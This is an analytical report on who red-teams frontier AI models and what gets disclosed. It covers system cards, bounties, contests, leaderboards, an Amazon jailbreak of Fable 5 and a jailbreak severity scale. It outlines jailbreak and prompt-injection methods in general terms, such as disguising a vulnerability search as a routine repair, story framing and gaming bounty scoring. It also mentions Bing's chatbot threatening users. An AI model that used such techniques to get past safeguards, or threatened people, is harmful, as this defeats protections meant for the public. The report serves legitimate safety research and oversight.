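Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version sold to the public, has strict classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Only vetted users get direct access to Mythos. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later. Both documents cover much more than jailbreaks. The table includes only Anthropic's tests of its cybersecurity safeguards and the main tests in OpenAI's chapter on robustness.

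| Attacker | Model attacked | Reported effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Limit of 400 calls to the model, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs (people) | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs (people and software) | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable as a weapon |
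| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 with safeguards | 24 coding scenarios, 200 questions | No working exploit, useful answers to two questions |
| OpenAI's attacker models, fixed messages | Astra without production safeguards | A set of messages on biology, violence and cybersecurity | High refusal rates |
| OpenAI's attacker models, full conversations | Astra without production safeguards | Varying numbers of attempts | More robust than earlier models |
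| Gray Swan's collected attacks on agents | Astra with safeguards | 1,810 attacks, up to 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% success, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

Anthropic's automated attacker is a language model without safeguards that takes the role of a human red teamer. It finds out when a safeguard has blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A program then checks whether the attacker reached its goal inside a sealed test environment. A university group could build a similar system, but probably around a weaker model, and a company might close the group's account long before the testing finished. Anthropic doesn't have this problem, an advantage that Perez and colleagues had already noted for in-house teams in general.

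Anthropic attacked its finished product, including the classifiers, while OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model alone to see how well it resists without other safeguards. Neither choice is wrong, but because the tests differ, readers can't use the results to decide which product is safer.

In OpenAI's tests with full conversations, the model passes only if it withstands every one of n attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the model withstands a hundred in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). For anyone worried about an attacker who keeps trying, that figure is more informative than an average refusal rate.

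In a separate post about Astra, OpenAI reported that the model refused an average of 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a comparison can favour a new model, because OpenAI built its fixed test set from messages meant to get past earlier GPT models, and those models therefore do badly on it. To partly correct for this, OpenAI took half of the messages from an attacker that it had kept out of Astra's training.

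Prompt injection results depend on who runs the attacks. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page, to divert it from its task. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests, while Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. Gray Swan allowed up to 15 attempts, which explains some of the gap. But with a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed only about 3% of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably stronger than OpenAI's. Astra had also been trained against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in OpenAI's tests.

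### What a reader cannot check

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in its card in-house. It describes the outside cybersecurity tests in some detail, but doesn't say how many testers there were, what it paid them, or what they are allowed to publish themselves. It gives hours only for Trajectory Labs. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says that crowdworkers also do adversarial testing, but not how many. In its robustness chapter, OpenAI gives no hours and names only Gray Swan as an outside tester, although the summary of its card mentions a wider programme of internal and external jailbreak testing.

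Neither company publishes the attack messages in these chapters, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests as they can with JailbreakBench. The cards are also difficult to compare over time. After its previous report, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated test, added seven and changed the model that checks for cheating. It reran the test on three older models, so the comparison within the card is fair, but readers cannot compare the new results with those in earlier cards. OpenAI gives a similar warning about the scores in its older cards.

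The company also decides what counts as a break. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one involved permitted work and that, in the other ten, the testers had assembled material that its policy allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with a second, less capable model supplying crucial steps. Anthropic expects less capable models to manage the same thing unaided, but doesn't report having tested this. Anthropic was judging its own product, though its conclusions may well be right.

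A similar dispute had reached the press in June, when a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Anthropic later published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers are and are not meant to block, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so outsiders can now at least compare its rulings with a written standard. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily others could find the technique.

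Independent tests of the same models are a better check. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weakness was larger than overall averages suggested. This suggests caution about any single figure for a model's robustness. It does not contradict Anthropic's card, which covers a newer model and, in the tests above, only cybersecurity.

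In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red-teaming exercises in industry and the research literature and found that the term had no settled meaning. They accepted that companies may do useful work in private, but argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". That criticism doesn't fit an account of 74 hours and 6,500 requests on defined tasks, but it does apply to the looser statements in system cards, such as a mention of "rigorous" testing with no description.

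### How Microsoft describes its practice

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is a research paper about how Microsoft's red team works, based on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. All 26 authors were at Microsoft. The company set up the team in 2018, and at first it mostly tested older machine-learning systems and ordinary software security. The team looks for flaws, and the staff responsible for each product fix them.

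Microsoft's experience supports the argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, partly because a product contains much more than a model. One AI video service had a serious flaw caused by an outdated piece of ordinary video software. In another test, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when they were in an image. Microsoft's testers also study people who mean no harm, such as a distressed user asking a chatbot for advice, whereas jailbreak papers nearly always assume a hostile user.

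Microsoft's team built PyRIT, a free toolkit for automated red teaming that includes two attacks from academic research, PAIR and TAP. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit PyRIT with moving the team from fully manual testing to testing with automated support. The team still relied on human experts in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, because it found that models judged answers in those fields less reliably.

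The paper gives little evidence about the safety of Microsoft's products, though. It describes five case studies without naming the products, and the main text doesn't give the total number of flaws found or an overall success rate. Other companies could still learn from it how to organise a red team.

### Counting the safety papers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed papers published by three frontier developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 that could help make AI systems less prone to large-scale misuse or accidents, and put each one in the category that fitted best.

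| Category | Aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human preferences, even where people struggle to judge | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's reasoning from its internals | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | Keep behaviour acceptable on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous capabilities and tendencies | 9 | 11% |
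| Power-seeking tendencies | Understand and limit a model's pursuit of power | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create small examples of bad behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
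| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | 0% |

The three companies together published ten robustness papers in 31 months, or about one every three months. Jailbreak research makes up only part of that total, because the category also includes work on accidents, such as a driverless car failing to recognise an odd-looking stop sign. Some red-teaming papers may have been counted under safety evaluations instead.

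Delaney and colleagues included a paper if it was on one of the companies' websites or if its first author listed one of the companies as an employer. They went through the websites by hand and searched a preprint server for certain words in titles, so they could have missed papers with unusual titles and no link from a company site. They corrected their first version that September because an error in their code had left out relevant papers.

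The first-author rule is a sensible way to find research that companies lead, but it classifies some collaborations oddly and misses research that companies only join. Perez and colleagues' study counts as company work because its first author listed DeepMind, although he also listed New York University. Suffix search had two Google DeepMind authors, but its first author was from outside the three companies, so it would count only if Google DeepMind had put it on its website.

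The count also leaves out unpublished research and anything a company released other than as a paper, so it probably misses most of the testing in system cards. Delaney and colleagues think this matters especially for robustness, because details of how a company defends its models could help attackers, while interpretability papers carry much less of that risk. They conclude that companies may neglect robustness even less than the ten papers suggest. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how much work stays private, so the ten papers are best read as a minimum.

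### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Security is the best reason for companies to stay silent, but it doesn't justify withholding everything. A working attack is useful to criminals until the company fixes the flaw, and a detailed description of a filter may remain useful for longer. An attacker learns very little from the number of flaws a red team found or the hours it spent looking. Researchers can also publish a method without its most dangerous details, as Zou and colleagues did with their suffixes.

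Commercial reasons probably explain some of the rest. Delaney and colleagues note that safety research can also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots much more helpful, so a company might not want to share a similar discovery with its competitors. Ganguli and colleagues admitted to a fear of bad publicity, which is likely to be stronger now that the tested models are major products.

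Company red teamers also have less reason than academics to spend time writing papers. An academic who finds a new attack needs a publication to get credit for it, whereas a red teamer's job is done once colleagues have fixed the flaw. Writing up the finding may take weeks that are also needed for the next model release.

On the other hand, a good safety record helps a company attract customers and staff. Delaney and colleagues suggest that impressive interpretability papers help with hiring because technical people can recognise their quality, and a clever new defence could do the same. But a company gains most from publishing favourable results. OpenAI can advertise Astra as its "most robust frontier model to date" without disclosing much about the attacks it withstood. A paper on how to break Astra would be more useful to other researchers but could make the model harder to sell.

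Companies also have strong reasons to work on robustness. Microsoft's reputation suffered in 2023 when its Bing chatbot threatened users, and buyers in fields such as surgery or transport will expect very reliable systems. A company benefits from a more robust product whether or not it publishes its methods, which supports Delaney and colleagues' view that some of the work is hidden.

Regulation pushes companies towards disclosure, though mainly of risk assessments. Anthropic also uses its framework for assessing severe risks, under which it engages outside evaluators, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such rules give companies a reason to test their models and document the tests, but companies can still influence how hard the tests are. Delaney and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive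 to design evaluations their models will pass. They argue that paying an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because a firm that wants more work has a reason to go easy on the client.

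## What do bounties, contests, outside testers and governments add?

A company that offers a bounty pays only for successful attacks, which gives participants a strong incentive to find flaws, while a testing firm on contract is paid whether or not it breaks the product. Bounties and contests have brought in hundreds of outside attackers, most of whom never write a paper about what they find. Nonprofits, government institutes and competitors test the same models under other arrangements. How much the public learns depends largely on who paid for the attack and what the attacker agreed to beforehand.

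### Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks

The best-documented bounty tested Constitutional Classifiers, a pair of language models that Anthropic built to filter a chat model's conversations. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the chat model writes it and can cut it off partway. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden subjects and had another model produce many examples of each.

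*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme that tested prototype classifiers. Anthropic set ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer. Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, a company that organises bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 messages and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants included professors, other academic researchers, professional red teamers and newcomers, so a bounty can draw on university expertise without involving a university.

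Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and the estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour.

The participants sent in 113 reports. None contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained a jailbreak that got more than six by that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no jailbreak got more than five. One report had looked like a complete success, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testers who attacked the classifier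 alone would have missed that error.

The result was good, but the prototype could not have been sold because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat website. Many of the best reports also exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that earned points through volume. Anthropic then built a more practical version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model alone, but at first it tested this version only with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the success rate of those attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

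### The public demonstration and the later rounds

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The same number of people got past the first question, so the count probably leaves out everyone who failed that question.

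No one got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and one of them, a team of two, used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 and published their names and a general description of the techniques that worked best. It noted that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched a real product.

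Anthropic kept running bounties as it rebuilt the system, and raised the top prize to between $25,000 and $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the system. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries | Attacks that got all eight answers |
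|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 1.87 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 0.89 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 0.88 | None in full detail |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal signals | 0.51 | None in full detail |

The trend is encouraging but rests on small numbers. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the oldest version with 695,000 queries, and two in the next version with 226,000. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the next version, so the difference could be luck. Anthropic also changed the prizes and half of the questions between rounds.

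According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third version, but expert red teamers outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues do not name these red teamers, though they thank the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, for testing various versions. A bounty that ends without a winner therefore shows only that the prize did not attract a successful attack, not that no such attack exists.

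Everyone who wrote that paper works at Anthropic. For both papers, the company paid for the attacks, received them in full and published the statistics. Outsiders carried out most of the attacks, but they appear in the later paper only as "red-teamers" in the acknowledgements.

### Which companies pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI's bounties concern biology. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 that July for a single prompt that would get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. It made the same offer for GPT-5 a month later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, reduced the number of questions to five. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent and doubled the prize to $50,000.

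Applicants need OpenAI's approval and must sign a secrecy agreement. OpenAI then receives every prompt and answer, but very little becomes public. In its July announcement, OpenAI did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. Outsiders therefore know far less about OpenAI's program than about Anthropic's early bounty.

Most developers offer nothing comparable. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that a bounty is the wrong tool because such problems take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because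 some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Neither is neutral, since Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds jailbreaks professionally, and Rich Barton-Cooper has reported one to SpaceXAI and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic opened another reporting channel in mid-2026, for jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from its Fable 5 model. Anyone can submit one without signing a secrecy agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company. Anthropic does not pay for these reports.

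OpenAI's bounty programme for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes other users' accounts, is separate from its bounties for jailbreaks. In November 2026 it increased most of the rewards for software flaws and added bonuses. The top base reward is still $100,000, but bonuses can bring the total for an exceptional finding up to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. This money pays for traditional security research and should not be counted as spending on jailbreaks.

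### Gray Swan's contests

The main difference between a contest and a bounty is that several companies can share the cost of a contest and have the same crowd attack all their models. The best-known host is Gray Swan AI, a Pittsburgh start-up founded by three of the researchers who wrote the 2023 suffix attack paper, including Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive. In a count by sector, his work on that paper belongs under universities and his work on the contests under other companies.

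Gray Swan opened its Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models, in September 2024. Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that contestants in the first competition jailbroke models from every company. The best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Contestants often broke open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever contestant could usually break one within about a day.

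The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the start-up Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes. Contestants attack AI agents through prompt injection. A human has to direct each attack, even if AI tools help.

About 15,000 people had joined the Arena's chat channel by the time of the relaunch, but the number who seriously attack models is surely much smaller. Fredrikson said fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot. Gray Swan now offers training exercises and certificates to bring in beginners.

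The attacks are useful long after a competition ends. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against attacks that Gray Swan had collected. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the developers, where contestants sign secrecy agreements and sometimes attack models that have no safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all clients, so Gray Swan has a commercial reason to be careful about what it publishes, but it also needs lively public contests to find its best testers.

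### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI tested the main models of four companies without giving the developers a say in the test's design. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the models in the same way and published a ranking in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

They began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for instance by presenting it as part of a story or document. The others strengthen or disguise the attack, or follow it up with another message. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many to test, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

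The team then tested the 1,500 attacks in three rounds. In each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), an attack first had to work on at least four of eight harmful requests and then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both rounds were tested on all 72 requests in the domain. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

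| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. But where random attacks did well, expert-guided ones nearly always did too, so the expert had not found new kinds of weakness. The newer Grok 4.5 withstood all the attacks on biology, ten of which had been universal against Grok 4.3, but it did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other domains.

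The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks would, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is only 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). An attacker should then expect to need more than 300 tries. FAR.AI's calculation also corrects for near-duplicate attacks, but a larger test that still found nothing would likewise have produced a higher bound. All the costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are much more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a terrorist would spend.

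The test probably undercounts successful jailbreaks. GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers, and in a check against 600 human labels it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. At those error rates, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the cut-off. Nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were correct. The specialists who reviewed the chemistry and explosives requests found them more open to innocent readings than the rest.

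Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies, such as suffix search, because running one against each model and request would have cost too much. This was the largest omission, and these methods are the most likely to defeat a well-defended model. On 3 August, weeks after the test, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had already warned, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a model with no universal jailbreaks in the test "is not certified secure".

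FAR.AI took most of the building blocks from published papers, public code, and the forums and chat servers where hobbyists trade jailbreaks, and invented only a few itself. It usually adapted the ideas rather than copying the text, because companies quickly block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. This is good evidence that academics and hobbyists still supply ideas that work on some leading products. It also reflects badly on the two companies at the bottom, because their competitors already had defences against the same ideas.

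FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Governments, developers and established security researchers can request that version, while everyone else gets the results without the working attacks. The nonprofit also tests unreleased models for many developers and had worked on Anthropic's classifiers, so it isn't a complete outsider and may have a reason to favour its partners. However, using the same attacks on every model left it little room to do so.

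### What government institutes test

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, examine what a new model could do in the wrong hands and how well its safeguards would prevent that misuse. The British institute publishes some of its findings on dangerous abilities under its own name. In 2026 it released evaluations of the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 and of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier relative of Fable 5.

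The institute's tests of safeguards are harder to assess. It attacked a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers before the first paper, and both institutes attacked later versions. Anthropic thanked them, but its papers do not give separate results for their attacks, so readers can't tell how long government testers needed or how their success compared with that of the bounty hunters.

Staff of the British institute also write attack papers. Xander Davies, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues published a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking in 2026, which Timm and colleagues list among the adaptive attacks they left out. Davies also wrote a paper with FAR.AI staff on attacking several layers of safeguards at once. Anyone can read this research, as they can a university's, but few academics can work as closely with the companies as these researchers do.

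The American institute, CAISI, took a more direct role in June 2026, when the US government restricted Fable 5. CAISI researchers tested the model's safeguards before and after Anthropic strengthened them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is Anthropic's own summary of their verdict, in a post announcing that the model was back on sale. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff time and computing power. The developer therefore shares the cost of testing its own model with the taxpayers who fund the institutes.

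### How Amazon's finding took Fable 5 off the market

The jailbreak with the greatest consequences so far reportedly came from Amazon. It develops its own AI models, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to White House officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

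Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, reviewed the finding, and Willison (2026) quotes her account. The researchers gave the models software with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to look for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as an ordinary repair. They then took several more steps by hand to turn its work into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris agreed that the jailbreak was easy, as Kahn (2026) reported, but thought that Fable's value to people defending software outweighed the risk.

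Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify some flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same work to less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Several of them found the same flaws, and all of them could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also said that it had set Fable's classifiers to block a wide range of probably harmless work as a safety margin, and that Amazon had unlocked some of this work but nothing dangerous.

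According to Tom's Hardware (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem before the government stepped in. Anthropic's account does not mention a refusal. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block the searches for software flaws that the jailbreak allowed.

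These accounts can be reconciled. The safeguard failed at something Anthropic had built it to do, but the failure seems to have given attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic's best evidence for the second point is its comparison with other models, and Moussouris's view supports it. Anthropic named those models but did not publish the requests or the code, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison.

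The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupts ordinary customers' harmless programming more often.

Pliny the Liberator claimed in June to have broken Fable 5, and Schneier (2026) drew attention to the claim in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers he posted had not come from Fable 5 and that others contained only general information. He received no bounty and was under no secrecy agreement, so his evidence was public immediately, but there was no neutral body to judge it. Anthropic has taken his work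 seriously before. Sharma and colleagues cite one of his earlier jailbreaks as an example of a universal attack, and report that none of the successful attacks on their classifiers used it.

### A scale for how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic argued that the episode had escalated partly because companies and governments had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version in July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

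An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the points. The most important criterion is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If it adds nothing, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can already find the flaw. Assessors may raise the final rating if the points seem to understate the danger, but they may not lower it.

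Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it under this method, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. The rule is reasonable, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little direct harm. It also suits Anthropic, which had made the same argument in its own defence a few weeks earlier. A simple technique that exposes only harmless work today could still mean that the safeguard would fail on something worse.

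Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed the scale and urged other developers to help extend it to biological and other weapons. They also wanted an independent organisation to receive and grade jailbreaks, because a company has an incentive to give low grades to reports about its own product. Anthropic's draft scale covers only cybersecurity, and no agreed version appears to have replaced it by early December 2026.

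## What share of the published research comes from each sector?

A count of jailbreak papers by sector is hard to find and may not exist. Researchers have collected hundreds of these papers and classified the attacks in them, but the studies that record where authors work cover all of AI safety or all of AI. Companies' share ranges from about 3% in one of these studies to 52% in another, largely because the studies differ in what they count and how. They are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that universities write most of the published work on jailbreaks and that frontier developers lead only a few per cent of it.

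### The size of the literature

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the largest collections of attack papers. All four authors work at Palo Alto Networks, a security company. The collection contains 932 papers on the security of language models, posted on the preprint server arXiv between early 2023 and the first half of 2026. The researchers took the papers from a public database run by Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro list every attack that each paper mentions, then merged duplicates, which left 2,521 distinct attacks. Jailbreaking techniques appear in 712 of the papers and prompt injection in 192.

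Some of the 712 papers study defences or benchmarks and mention attacks without introducing a new jailbreak. Suffix search alone appears in 376 of the 932 papers, under 29 different names. Attacks meant to get past a model's safety training fell from 92% of the distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, as more researchers turned to hijacking AI agents. The number of jailbreak papers therefore depends on whether those newer attacks are counted as jailbreaks.

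Iyer and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal and the defence bypassed, so their categories don't show who devised the attacks. *Security Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a study of publication records, finds the same surge after 2023 and maps it by keyword, theme, author and source. The Promptfoo collection would be a good starting point for a count by sector, but Promptfoo publishes no formal rules for what it includes. Because the collection consists of preprints, it also leaves out system cards and company blog posts.

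### Counting rules

If a paper has n authors and s of them work in a given sector, there are several reasonable methods for crediting that sector. The last column of the table shows the result of each method for a paper by nine university researchers and one company researcher, who is listed last.

| Rule | Credit to the sector | Credit to companies in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | 1 if s is at least 1 | 1 |
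| Fractional counting | s/n | 0.1 |
| First author | 1 if the first author works in the sector | 0 |
| Sole authorship | 1 only if s equals n | 0 |

A sector's share under fractional counting is at least its share under the sole-authorship rule and at most its share under the any-author rule. When a study doesn't publish enough detail to calculate the fractional share, the other two figures still give its lower and upper limits.

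*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open datasets, published between June 2018 and December 2024, for testing or improving the safety of language models. Teams from universities and nonprofits produced 69 of them, mixed teams 45, and teams made up entirely of company staff 30.

| Rule | Companies | Universities and nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authorship | 30 (21%) | 69 (48%) |
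| Fractional counting, if mixed teams were half company staff | 52.5 (36%) | 91.5 (64%) |
| Any author | 75 (52%) | 114 (79%) |

Companies produced a fifth of the datasets on their own and were involved in more than half overall. The any-author figures add up to 131% because each mixed dataset counts for both sides. The middle row is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't give the make-up of the mixed teams. If company staff were a tenth of the authors on those teams, the companies' share would be 24%, and if they were nine tenths, it would be 49%.

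The review's count of 144 covers only text datasets that anyone can download, so it measures who shares datasets rather than who builds them. Röttger and colleagues also looked at the documents that accompanied 29 leading models. Sixteen reported safety results, and 11 of those relied at least partly on undisclosed data.

Only 13 of the 144 datasets directly concern jailbreaks. All date from August 2023 or later, and their creators designed them to draw unsafe answers from models trained to refuse. The main text of the review doesn't break the 13 down by sector. Readers could probably calculate the shares from the review's public spreadsheet and code, but with so few datasets, moving two from one sector to another would change both sectors' shares by about 15 percentage points.

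In the review, Stanford and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, each had an author on 15 datasets, Meta on 13 and Anthropic on nine. But 101 of the 156 organisations appear only once, so a study of only the most prolific would miss most of them.

### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues studied research published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, a free index of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added research that Anthropic and OpenAI had posted on their websites. From a total of 9,439 papers, they used a keyword search and then an AI classifier to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability.

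| Measure | Six universities | Five companies | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, counted whole | 795 | 383 | 33% |
| Safety papers, fractional | 438 | 255 | 37% |
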